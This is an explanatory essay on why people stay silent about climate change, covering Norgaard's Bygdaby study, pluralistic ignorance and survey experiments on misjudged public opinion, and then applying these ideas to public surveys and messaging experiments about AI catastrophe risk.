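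The sociologist Ottar Hellevik, who analysed those surveys, expected worry to fall from its 1989 level of 40% because he thought people cannot live with extreme pessimism for long and start looking for brighter signs. He also checked whether Norwegians had become more confident that others were solving the problem. The share who disagreed that businesses quickly clean up environmental damage rose from 45% in 1995 to 55% in 2001. In 2001, only 14% expected the environment to improve, while 31% expected it to get worse.

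These answers make it unlikely that worry fell because people grew more confident. They fit the idea that people were protecting themselves from anxiety, but each person could do that alone, so the answers do not show that communities organise it. The 1989 figure may also have been unusually high, in which case part of the fall was a return to normal.

Despite this objection, researchers can still test the social part of the theory without reading anyone's mind. It predicts that many people who say nothing about climate change are privately concerned about it, and that they are more willing to speak or act when the people around them do. Researchers have since tested parts of these predictions with surveys.

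### Other explanations for doing nothing

Norgaard argues that if residents found climate change too disturbing to think about, they cannot have been indifferent to it, and she gives this as a reason for using the word "denial". In an academic review of the book, Harding (2015) similarly distinguishes these residents from politicians who dispute the science, because the residents had many reasons to deceive themselves but no interest in deceiving others.

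Norgaard questions whether more urgent worries explain why people did not act. She argues that in rich countries what counts as urgent is partly a social norm, since nobody strictly needs an annual holiday abroad. She also cites evidence that people facing more danger are not always more concerned. In a 2007 international survey, people in the Netherlands were among the least concerned about climate change, despite their country's exposure to rising seas. Americans who lived on low ground within a mile of the coast were less likely than others to support government action on climate.

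This shows that exposure does not automatically produce concern, but it does not rule out competing priorities as an explanation. The Dutch may trust their sea defences, and people with homes on the coast may fear that climate policies would lower property values. Ruth Greenspan Bell, whose 2012 review Hulme quotes, summarised Norgaard's book as showing that people's present needs, desires and security overshadow less pressing concerns about the future. On her reading, Norgaard's explanation is similar to the one based on priorities.

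The idea that residents had too little influence is harder to dismiss. Even if Norway had stopped emitting greenhouse gases, global emissions would barely have changed. Skeptical Science suggests that "Norway is a little land" was a convenient excuse, because Norwegians were proud of how much their country had done for peace abroad. The comparison is imperfect, because a small country can host peace talks as well as a large one but can only cut as much as it emits. Norway had more influence as an oil exporter, so the excuse is less convincing there.

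Residents may also have expected other countries to do too little. In focus groups for the American Geophysical Union in 1999, which Norgaard discusses, people said they cared deeply about global warming but saw no real solution, and they kept changing the subject to more familiar ones such as moral decline. From the outside, this looks just like the silence in Bygdaby. The focus group report attributes the participants' avoidance mainly to doubt that anyone could solve the problem, and recommends convincing people that something can be done.

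Norgaard treats this helplessness as one of the painful emotions that people avoid, so the finding is compatible with her account. But the two explanations suggest different remedies. If residents had honestly concluded that nothing would work, evidence of a workable policy should have got them talking. If local norms kept them silent, such evidence would have made little difference until somebody broke the norm.

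Economists would add free riding, in which each person or country leaves the effort to others because everyone shares the benefit. In an endorsement on the University of Oregon's page for Norgaard's *Living in Denial* (2011), the sociologist James Jasper says that this is hardly a sufficient explanation for why people do not mobilise, and that her account is much better. He gives no argument there, but the town's silence supports him. Free riding can explain why someone keeps flying or refuses to pay a carbon tax. It does not so easily explain why people avoid a conversation when all they risk is some awkwardness, which is what the norms Norgaard describes are about.

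Readers who accept her description of the town may still doubt that "denial" is the right word for it. Hulme, in a 2011 review of the book, wrote that climate change creates contradictions between people's knowledge, values and actions that they cannot easily resolve. *Enlightened false consciousness* goes further and takes its title from the philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who used the phrase for people who know that what they do is wrong and do it anyway. Eirik fits that description well. He felt bad about the compromise he had made and could explain exactly why he kept flying, so he was not hiding the problem from himself.

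## Later tests of whether climate silence is social

Norgaard could not show whether people in Bygdaby kept quiet because they did not want to think about climate change or for some simpler reason. Later surveys and experiments have examined one simpler explanation, that people who care about climate change wrongly assume others don't. This mistake is common, although part of it comes from how people guess percentages in general. Correcting it has made people barely more willing to speak up and has hardly changed what they do, so the mistake is probably not the main cause of the silence.

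These studies test only part of Norgaard's account. They confirm that more people are concerned about climate change than talk about it, and some test whether people's willingness to talk depends on what they think others believe. They do not measure whether people avoid the subject because it frightens them or makes them feel guilty, or link silence to oil income.

Climate silence has persisted. *Naming, challenging and breaking the climate silence* (Marshall, 2016) cited a survey in which three-quarters of Americans rarely or never discussed global warming with family or friends. Ten years later, the figure was still 69%.

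### How people who care can silence one another

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most people hold a view but wrongly believe that most others don't share it. In the 1970s, for example, most white Americans supported desegregation but thought that most other white Americans opposed it.

The spiral of silence, a theory from the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, describes how such a mistake can sustain itself. People look for signs of what others think and are less willing to speak when they think they are in the minority. Suppose seven of ten colleagues worry about climate change and one loudly dismisses it. Each of the seven hears only the dismissive colleague, concludes that the office is sceptical, and says nothing, which gives the other six the same false impression.

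People in this office can stay quiet about climate change without finding it painful. A colleague who doesn't mention it at lunch might read about melting ice every evening. The norms of conversation that Norgaard describes work differently, because neighbours can know that everyone is worried and still treat the subject as too gloomy for small talk.

### Students who thought their classmates disagreed

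*Climate of silence* (Geiger and Swim, 2016) tested whether people keep quiet about climate change when they think others disagree. In a pilot survey of 89 American students, only 30% recognised that most students were concerned about climate change.

In the first main study, 305 Pennsylvania State University students who did not doubt climate change chose the graph they thought best showed other students' opinions on it. Six weeks later, they imagined sitting in the library with four classmates when the weather came up, and rated how likely they would be to discuss climate change, from −2 (very unlikely) to 2 (very likely). Those who thought most students doubted climate change averaged −0.85, compared with −0.23 for those who thought most were concerned. Students who thought others were disengaged averaged −0.40 and those who thought others were divided averaged −0.44, neither clearly different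 from the average for those who thought most were concerned.

Even the students who thought most others shared their concern were, on average, unlikely to raise the subject, so they were keeping quiet for some reason other than thinking that few classmates were concerned.

Some of the students whom the researchers counted as mistaken also had a defensible view. In the larger group they were recruited from, 38% called themselves concerned or very concerned, 27% cautious and 26% disengaged. Concerned students were a majority only if the cautious ones are included, so a student who placed most others in the middle of the scale was not obviously wrong. Students who thought that most others doubted climate change were clearly wrong, since only 9% did.

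These students also expected to look less competent if they spoke, but not less likeable. Geiger and Swim conclude that people stay silent because they fear losing respect. In their analysis, however, expected competence accounts for only about a seventh of the gap in willingness (0.09 of 0.62 points).

If gloomy talk breaks a social rule, as Norgaard argues, people might expect others to see them as complainers for it. In this study, students' expectations of seeming like complainers were unrelated to what they thought other students believed. But the study could not have detected a rule against gloom if it silenced everyone equally, whatever they thought their classmates believed.

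The second study was an experiment with 194 students. They used electronic clickers to report how concerned they were about climate change, and the experimenter then displayed a fake graph of the whole class's answers. In some classes the graph showed that most students were concerned, and in others that most were unconcerned. The students then learned that they were about to discuss climate change in small groups, and rated how willing they were to take part.

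Concerned students were more willing to talk about climate change when the graph showed a concerned class, and doubters were more willing when it showed an unconcerned one. A wish to avoid frightening facts cannot easily explain this, because it would not make doubters more talkative among other doubters. Telling students that concern was rising or falling made no difference, although the spiral of silence theory predicts that it should.

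Everyone in a session saw the same graph, and the experiment must have had only about 8 to 18 sessions, since each had 11 to 24 students. The researchers analysed the students individually, which would make the result look too certain if the sessions differed in other ways. They also had no comparison group without a graph, so they can't rule out that the false picture of an unconcerned class discouraged concerned students more than the other graph encouraged them.

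### How far people misjudge public opinion

Adults outside universities also underestimate how many others are worried about climate change. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, asked 6,119 American adults what share of the public was worried about climate change and what share supported each of four climate policies. In national polls from the same year, 66% of Americans were at least somewhat worried, but the average guess was 43%. Support for the policies ranged from 66% to 80%, but the average guesses ranged from 37% to 43%.

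On average, Democrats, Republicans and independents all guessed that support was below half. Among people with similar politics, those in more liberal states guessed only slightly more accurately. Guesses were too low by about 25.5 points in the states that voted most heavily for Joe Biden in 2020, and by 28.1 points in those that voted most heavily for Donald Trump. People were no better at guessing opinion in their own state than in the whole country.

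In the largest survey, Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. The researchers, whom Evans interviewed in *Why global support for climate action is 'systematically underestimated'* (2024), found that 69% of people were willing. A majority was willing in 114 countries, yet in 110 countries most people thought that less than half of their fellow citizens would be. On average, people guessed that 43% would be willing, according to Our World in Data's *More people care about climate change than you think* (2024).

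In the richest fifth of countries, the share willing to pay was lower, at 62%. Andre and colleagues suggest that these countries still depend heavily on fossil fuels and can cope better with warming. This fits Norgaard's argument that prosperity gives people a reason not to dwell on climate change, but a survey about willingness to pay does not show why people don't talk about it.

People are more accurate about whether others accept the science. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2022 survey of 3,653 adults in 11 countries. (Sandra Geiger led this study, and Nathaniel Geiger led the student experiments.) Depending on the country, 71% to 88% of people believed that humans were at least partly causing climate change, and the average guess of that share ranged from 62% to 74%. The average guess was too low in every country,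 but it was still a clear majority. Someone who thinks that most fellow citizens accept human-caused warming has little reason to feel alone in accepting it.

### Why the guesses are wrong

Part of the error arises because people who are unsure of a percentage tend to guess near the middle, whatever the topic. Milligan (2026), in *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action*, reports on research by Kevin Tiede and colleagues with more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States. Participants guessed too low when a behaviour or opinion was common and too high when it was rare.

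The same pattern appears across the other surveys. The guesses vary much less than the real figures do.

| What people guessed | Survey | Real share | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilians who think humans are at least partly causing climate change | Geiger and colleagues | 88% | 67% |
| Americans who support wind and solar power on public land | Sparkman and colleagues | 80% | 43% |
| People willing to give 1% of income, 125 countries | Andre and colleagues | 69% | 43% |
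| Americans who support a carbon tax | Sparkman and colleagues | 67% | 37% |
| People willing to give 1% of income, Britain | Andre and colleagues | 48% | 37% |
| People willing to give 1% of income to the charity WWF | Tiede and colleagues | 37% | 34% |
| People who then gave it | Tiede and colleagues | 4% | 23% |

People's tendency to guess near 50% when unsure cannot fully explain the low guesses, though. It would produce guesses between 50% and 67% for the carbon tax, not 37%. General pessimism about other people may lower the guesses further. Our World in Data points out that in every country people also underestimate how happy others are. Sparkman and colleagues suggest that news coverage contributes by giving too much time to people who reject climate science. Regular viewers of conservative news guessed somewhat less accurately, but so did readers of small left-wing outlets.

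Respondents in the 125-country survey may also have been thinking about who would actually pay. Tiede and colleagues asked people whether they would give 1% of their household income to WWF, then gave them the chance to do so. Of the 37% who said they were willing, only about one in nine gave the money. Participants expected some people to back out, but far fewer than did. If the survey respondents were guessing how many people would pay, their average of 43% may have been too high rather than too low.

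Tiede warns against comparing the two figures too directly, because people might have given more if they'd had time to think and could choose the charity. Still, someone who says that others aren't prepared to do much about climate change may be describing their behaviour correctly, even if they misjudge their opinions.

### What happens when people learn the real figures

If people stay silent because they underestimate how many others care, accurate figures on public opinion should help. *Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs* (Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues, 2026) gives three possible reasons. People who learn that they are in the majority might feel free to speak, decide that acting is worthwhile because others will join in, or take other people's agreement as evidence that the science is right.

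In an early experiment, Mildenberger and Tingley (2019), in *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs*, found that people became more supportive of climate policy after they updated their beliefs about what others thought. Barnfield and colleagues report that Americans in the study were more likely to support a climate agreement with China when they learned that 98% of Chinese people believed global warming was happening. But that may be a special case, since a joint agreement is worth much more if the other country is likely to keep to it.

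In their 11-country study, Geiger and colleagues reminded all participants of their guess about how many people in their country accepted human-caused climate change, then showed half of them the real figure from a poll. Among participants who accepted it themselves, those who saw the figure were more willing to express their opinion to strangers, but only by 0.05 standard deviations, and the 90% interval (−0.02 to 0.11) included zero. Seeing the figure did not make them more willing to change how they lived or more supportive of government action.

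In a follow-up with 219 Brazilians, people who saw the real figure raised their estimates by about 11 points, so at least these participants seem to have taken in the information. The message may have done little because it concerned belief in climate change, and people already knew that most others believed in it. Even without seeing the figure, participants also rated their willingness to speak above 5 out of 7 on average. Many people who say they are willing to talk about climate change may never bring it up.

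Geiger and colleagues argue that even a tiny effect could matter, because each person who speaks up may encourage others to do the same. That would be the spiral of silence in reverse. They did not track anyone's conversations over time, so their survey cannot show whether this happens.

Barnfield and colleagues checked whether the effects of accurate information about public opinion last. They surveyed 2,801 Germans shortly before the 2021 election and showed half of them real poll results, including findings that 90% of Germans thought human activity contributed to warming and 84% thought the government was doing too little. Two weeks later, 2,019 of the participants answered again. Those who had seen the results still gave higher estimates of public support, especially if their first guesses had been low. But the information had only small, brief and mostly non-significant effects on their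 own opinions, their intentions and how likely they thought parliament was to pass climate laws.

Forgetting therefore cannot explain why the information had so little effect. But support for climate action was already high in Germany, which left less room for it to rise than there might be elsewhere.

Tiede and colleagues also measured what people did. Participants who were told that 68% of people were willing to give 1% of their income to WWF were more likely to say they would give too. Those told that only 4% had given were no more willing to donate, sign petitions or discuss climate change than people who received no information. Neither message had an obvious effect on actual donations.

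Hearing that few others would consider acting on climate change may influence people more than hearing that most would. In an American experiment that Barnfield and colleagues describe, Bolsen and colleagues falsely told participants that only a small minority accepted human-caused warming and would consider steps such as driving smaller cars. This made participants less willing to act. Telling people that a majority would consider such steps often had no effect. The first result gives some support to Newell's worry that communicators can discourage people by repeating that the public sees climate change as remote.

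The best argument for correcting these beliefs is that most of the experiments gave people figures for the wrong group. In Geiger and Swim's first study, students' willingness to talk was related to what they thought other students believed, but not to what they thought the American public believed. A German who learns that 84% of the country wants more government action can still assume that her colleagues don't. A fairer test would give people true figures about their own workplace or town and then count how often they discussed climate change. Geiger and Swim's classroom experiment came closest to this, but it used false figures.

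### Telling the two kinds of silence apart

People who do not want to know about climate change and people who wrongly think nobody else cares about it can both stay silent on the subject at a dinner table, but they should behave differently in other situations.

| Situation | If people do not want to know | If they wrongly think nobody else cares | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| They learn that most others care | They stay quiet | They speak up more | Real national figures made people barely more willing to speak |
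| They think the people around them agree | They stay quiet | They talk freely | Students who thought most others were concerned were still unlikely to raise the subject |
| They doubt climate change and think others are concerned | This explanation does not apply | They also go quiet | Doubters were less willing to talk in a class that seemed concerned |
| They are alone | They avoid news about it | They read it as usual | These studies did not test this |

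The evidence about doubters is the clearest sign that people adjust what they say to their audience, but it comes from students in a classroom, where many probably did not know what the others thought. Most Americans rarely discuss global warming even with close friends and relatives. Misjudging others' opinions is less likely to explain that silence, because people usually have some idea of what those close to them believe.

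The results in the first two rows suggest that many people would stay quiet even if they knew that others cared. This is evidence against pluralistic ignorance as the main explanation, but only weak evidence for Norgaard's. People might also stay quiet because they are only mildly worried and not very interested, or because they see no point in discussing a problem they think they can't solve. Geiger and Swim acknowledge that researchers still need to distinguish people who choose to stay silent from people who are not interested.

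The most useful missing evidence is about what people do in private. Researchers could let people choose privately between a climate story and an equally serious story about something else. If worried people avoided the climate story more than unworried people did, boredom or fear of what others think would be unlikely to explain it. Some of Norgaard's interviewees said they limited how much they read about climate change, which is more consistent with avoidance than with either of those explanations.

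Pluralistic ignorance also fits Bygdaby less well than a lecture hall. Residents openly linked the missing snow to climate change, which gave one another some sign of worry. They may still have underestimated how much their neighbours cared, but Norgaard did not ask them to estimate this.

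## Surveys and experiments on the distance of AI risk

People rate an AI catastrophe as less likely than present harms from AI such as biased decisions, and Americans who compared campaign messages ranked those about extinction last. Psychological distance could explain both results, but so could a belief that the catastrophe won't happen, and the studies do not separate the two. In the experiment most like the climate ones, telling people that AI would replace workers sooner did not generally make them more worried.

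### Climate change and AI catastrophe on each dimension

| Dimension | Climate change | AI catastrophe | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Harm has begun and is growing | Nothing has happened yet, and forecasts of powerful AI vary widely | Partly |
| Space | Harm varies from place to place | Extinction would reach everywhere, but there is no particular place to picture | Poorly |
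| Social distance | Poorer countries and later generations face the worst | Everyone alive at the time would be a victim, but nobody in particular | Poorly |
| Hypotheticality | Scientists agree on the cause but are less sure of the impacts | There is no past case, and experts disagree about the danger itself | Only for uncertainty about impacts |

Climate change and AI risk are most comparable in their distance in time, because both involve harm that may come years after the decisions that cause it. But the public has no settled view of when powerful AI will arrive. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that American adults surveyed in 2023 typically expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in five years. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a survey of the Swedish public, found that about a third of respondents expected superintelligent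 machines that nobody could control, and that many thought such machines were more than 20 years away. The two surveys asked different questions, so the gap between their results is weak evidence of a difference between Swedes and Americans.

People's short-term forecasts can also fit badly with their long-term ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 that asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and 2037 among the public. Yet the public expected almost as much progress as the experts by the end of 2026, with task length rising from 1.5 hours to 3. Even if growth were linear, at 1.5 hours every eight months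 or so, task length would reach eight hours in 2029, so a failure to appreciate exponential growth can't fully explain the public's later date. People may have a general sense that big changes are far off, or they may not have compared their two answers.

People's forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive also don't show when, or whether, they expect a catastrophe. Someone can expect superintelligence in five years and expect it to be harmless. By contrast, people who say that climate change is already affecting their country have usually accepted that there is something to worry about.

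Campaigners can make the danger of a flood local by naming the reader's town, but they cannot do this with an AI catastrophe. Extinction would affect every town, so readers would learn nothing new about the danger from seeing their own town named. People in rich northern countries may be right that climate change will hurt others more, but they have no similar reason to feel safer from extinction.

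For the same reason, people cannot consistently think that extinction threatens everyone else more than themselves, unless they expect to die of something else first. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone in the next 40 years, and an 80% chance that they would still be alive when it happened. Their own risk of dying this way is then 8%, close to humanity's 10%. A lasting disaster short of extinction could still hurt some people much more than others.

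The comparison with climate change is weakest on hypotheticality. Communicators can't point to temperature records or past damage for AI catastrophe, so they have to persuade people with an argument, and experts dispute some of its steps.

Nuclear war is a closer comparison, because a full-scale one has never happened either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, note that the 1983 television film *The Day After* nevertheless influenced public opinion about nuclear weapons. They attribute this to viewers having seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and to many having lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. Most people know of AI takeover only from films such as *The Terminator*, which make it easy to imagine but also make it seem like fiction. A more vivid message could therefore make the danger less believable.

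### Menon and Zhang's experiment with dates

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people worry more about AI when its threat to jobs is predicted to come sooner. In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 American adults and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. They also read that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The fourth group received no date.

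Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about job losses and their support for several policies.

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports in its abstract that reading an earlier date generally did not increase people's concern about job losses or their support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups that had read a date, those people were more concerned about unemployment caused by technology than people who had not read one, but no more supportive of the policies.

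UC Merced's news story *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but also that only the 2060 date raised worry significantly. These statements conflict, and the study's abstract does not support the first as a general finding, because reading a prediction with any date raised concern and a closer date generally did not raise it further.

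The second statement is compatible with the abstract, but it does not show that 2060 worried people more than 2026 did. If the groups were about equal in size, each had around 610 people, which gives a comparison of two groups an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations. If the effects were smaller than that, chance could determine which date reached statistical significance, as with the Canadian climate posters.

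Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than the earlier dates. If so, moving the threat closer in time made it seem less likely, whereas construal level theory predicts that an event that feels nearer in time should also feel more likely. The experiment would then have changed two kinds of distance in opposite directions, and their effects on worry could have cancelled out.

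According to the news story, the dates also did not meaningfully change when people expected job losses to occur, although participants may have moved their predictions slightly earlier. If that is right, the experiment has the same weakness as many climate experiments, in that its message hardly changed how near people thought the threat was.

Zhang's earlier paper, *No Rage Against the Machines* (2022), also concluded that the threat of automation does not change people's policy preferences. Menon and Zhang connect their result with other research in which making people feel closer to a risk did not necessarily increase their support for policies to reduce it.

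Both papers are about jobs, and it is hard to know whether the result would carry over to extinction. The date may not have moved some participants because they expected to retire, retrain or find other work, none of which would help in a catastrophe. Most of the policies were also ways to protect workers, which people may support or oppose for reasons unrelated to AI. An experiment on extinction would have to ask about measures such as safety testing or a halt to development. Credibility could also be a bigger problem, because participants would probably find extinction by 2030 even harder to believe than mass unemployment by then.

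### Worry about other workers and worry about oneself

Workers worry much more about AI's effects on other workers than on themselves. *Substance or Spectacle?*, a paper from the Phoenix Center, a policy institute in Washington, analysed a Pew Research Center survey from December 2022. Nearly three in four workers were concerned about AI's effects on workers in general, but only one in three were concerned for themselves.

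That survey dates from soon after ChatGPT's release, but 2025 polls cited by Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that the gap persisted. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. In a Pew survey of more than 5,200 American workers, 32% thought AI would mean fewer job opportunities for them in the long run. The questions differ, so the two figures don't measure the size of the gap precisely.

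As with flooding, people who worry more about others than about themselves may be judging their own risk correctly. If AI put a fifth of workers out of a job, four out of five would still be employed.

Heavy users of AI were about as concerned for workers in general as light users, but more of them were concerned for themselves. They may have seen what the systems can do and realised that their own work was at risk. But people whose jobs are easiest to automate may also use AI the most, in which case heavy users had more reason to worry from the start.

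Information about personal risk can change what people intend to do, at least when it is specific. Golin and Rauh told workers how likely they were to lose their jobs to automation. This increased workers' stated likelihood of joining a union to protect their jobs, but not of retraining or changing occupation. Most of the effect came from workers whose risk was higher than they had thought. Menon and Zhang gave people a general date, which participants could accept while still believing that their own job was safe. The outcomes differ too, since a union might protect the person who joins it, while a new government programme depends on many other people.

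People can also care about a risk that they do not expect to affect them. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where two of Trippenbach's team work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, and grouped them by attitude. One group, the "World Guardians", felt little threat from AI to their own jobs. But they were almost twice as likely as others to worry that it would make life harder for future generations, and 60% thought there was too little regulation. Another group, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", worried mainly about their own work and finances. Both groups were more politically active than average.

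These groups do not show what causes people to act, because the researchers selected them partly for their concern and political activity. But they suggest that a campaign could lose support if it assumed everyone needs a personal reason to care.

### Headlines about extinction and present harms

Critics argue that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June.

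Hoes and Gilardi showed each participant in three groups five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks from AI, another about its immediate risks, and the third about its benefits. A fourth group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ only in topic.

In the third experiment, everyone separately rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each outcome (capability), how likely the outcome was within the next ten years (likelihood), and how significant it would be if it happened (impact). They rated existential risks well below immediate ones on capability and likelihood, but about the same on impact.

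The five headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points. That increase is a smaller share of the scale, and it was not significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests.

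The effects of those headlines on ratings of immediate risks were inconsistent:

| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, five-point scale | First | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability, five-point scale | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, ten-point scale | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, ten-point scale | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
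| Likelihood, ten-point scale | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, ten-point scale | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, ten-point scale | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the second experiment's drop in perceived impact looks like distraction, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. If anything, reading about extinction made some people think AI was also more capable of causing immediate harm.

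This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make people dismiss present harms, but weaker evidence about what happens when newspapers, funders and governments concentrate on extinction for years. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), makes this point and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Unlike a survey respondent, a minister with one bill to pass has to choose between problems.

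The experiments are also weaker evidence about worry than their publicity implies, because none of the three main ratings measured how worried respondents were. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says respondents were much more worried about present risks than about future catastrophes. But a person could think a catastrophe is unlikely and still find it more frightening than a present risk.

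People rated the impact of extinction about as high as that of immediate risks but doubted that it would happen, which fits disbelief at least as well as distance. If they had put the threat out of mind because it felt remote, they might also have played down how bad it would be. It is still odd that they did not rate its impact higher, since extinction would be far worse than biased software. Perhaps they gave both high scores, or rated extinction without thinking much about what it would mean.

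The likelihood question also combined two dimensions of distance, probability and time, because it asked only about the next ten years. Someone who expected AI to cause a catastrophe in 2050 should have rated it very unlikely. Immediate and existential risks differ in evidence and familiarity as well as distance, so the gap between their ratings cannot show how much distance alone matters.

### Why messages about extinction come last

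Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages might move people to political action. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting their representative.

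Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest. According to the paper's abstract, they came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results they came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24.

The method produces a ranking, so a message can rank last and still persuade people. Someone willing to sign a petition about either jobs or extinction still had to prefer one of them. The method also relies on people to predict what would make them act. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the issue as political, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The highest-scoring theme may therefore produce less political action than one would expect from its score.

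Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health. Without it, the average would have been about zero, meaning that people chose the messages as best and worst equally often. Better messages about extinction might also have scored higher, although the researchers found that theme mattered more than framing.

The authors have a practical interest in the answer. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, and the paper looks for ways to mobilise the public to demand AI regulation. This does not make the ranking wrong, and since they also take the danger of extinction seriously, they had no obvious reason to want those messages to fail. But they were recommending a strategy of campaigning on harms close to people's lives and using the resulting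 pressure to win rules that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

The researchers offer three psychological reasons why messages about extinction fail. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more with things they can relate to their own experience. The researchers acknowledge that they inferred these reasons from other research and did not test them on AI.

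Avoidance of death does not explain their own evidence well. Internet searches about AI and suicide rose sharply in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also concern mass death, did better than messages about extinction. Misjudging exponential growth does not explain the ranking well either, because people who underestimate how fast AI will improve should also underestimate the threat to jobs.

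Lack of personal experience fits better. Most people can imagine losing a job or a child, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. This explanation is close to psychological distance, but it does not depend on construal level theory.

But disbelief would produce the same ranking. People who think a catastrophe is very unlikely have little reason to contact their representative about one, however well they can picture it. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which both experts and the public consider catastrophic risks from AI unlikely. They treat this as confirmation of the psychological barriers, but it could instead be why the messages failed. To separate disbelief from distance, researchers could ask people how likely they think a catastrophe is and how remote it feels, then compare people who gave the same likelihood. If those who felt it was more remote were less willing to act,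 distance would matter apart from disbelief.

Disbelief may be only part of the explanation, because around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In the Seismic Foundation's survey, similar shares were concerned about AI's effects on relationships (60%) and jobs (57%). However, people asked about losing control may have had something much milder than extinction in mind.

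This concern does not make AI a political priority. People in the same survey ranked it as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) wrote in March that AI had still not strongly polarised voters in advanced democracies, and ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to investigate why. Public opinion may have changed since then, and the survey ranking, from June 2025, is especially likely to be out of date.

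Many people are concerned about AI risk but give it low priority, which resembles what Norgaard found in Bygdaby, but here too they may just think other problems are more urgent. Testing for socially organized denial would require studies of how people talk about AI, like those on climate silence.

### A Harvard audience before and after a talk

Direct argument can change some people's estimates of how likely an AI catastrophe is. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, drawing out his case and raising counterarguments. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

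Before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. They were asked to assume that companies would develop AI largely without outside interference. Their answers therefore estimate the risk under that assumption rather than the overall risk, which also depends on whether governments step in.

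The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. This makes the change look larger than it was, because the median can jump a whole range when only a few people change their answers. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

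People who knew less about the subject changed their minds more:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Went up | Went down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The fall among experts comes from only two people. The larger changes among newcomers are more informative, but these newcomers were unusual. They had chosen to spend an evening hearing about a book with a title about everyone dying, and before the event their estimates were similar to those of people who knew a great deal about the subject.

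The audience was already far more worried than the public. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and afterwards 96% did. In a July 2023 poll of American voters, 70% agreed with the same statement, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Those surveys are older, so a change in opinion could explain some of the difference.

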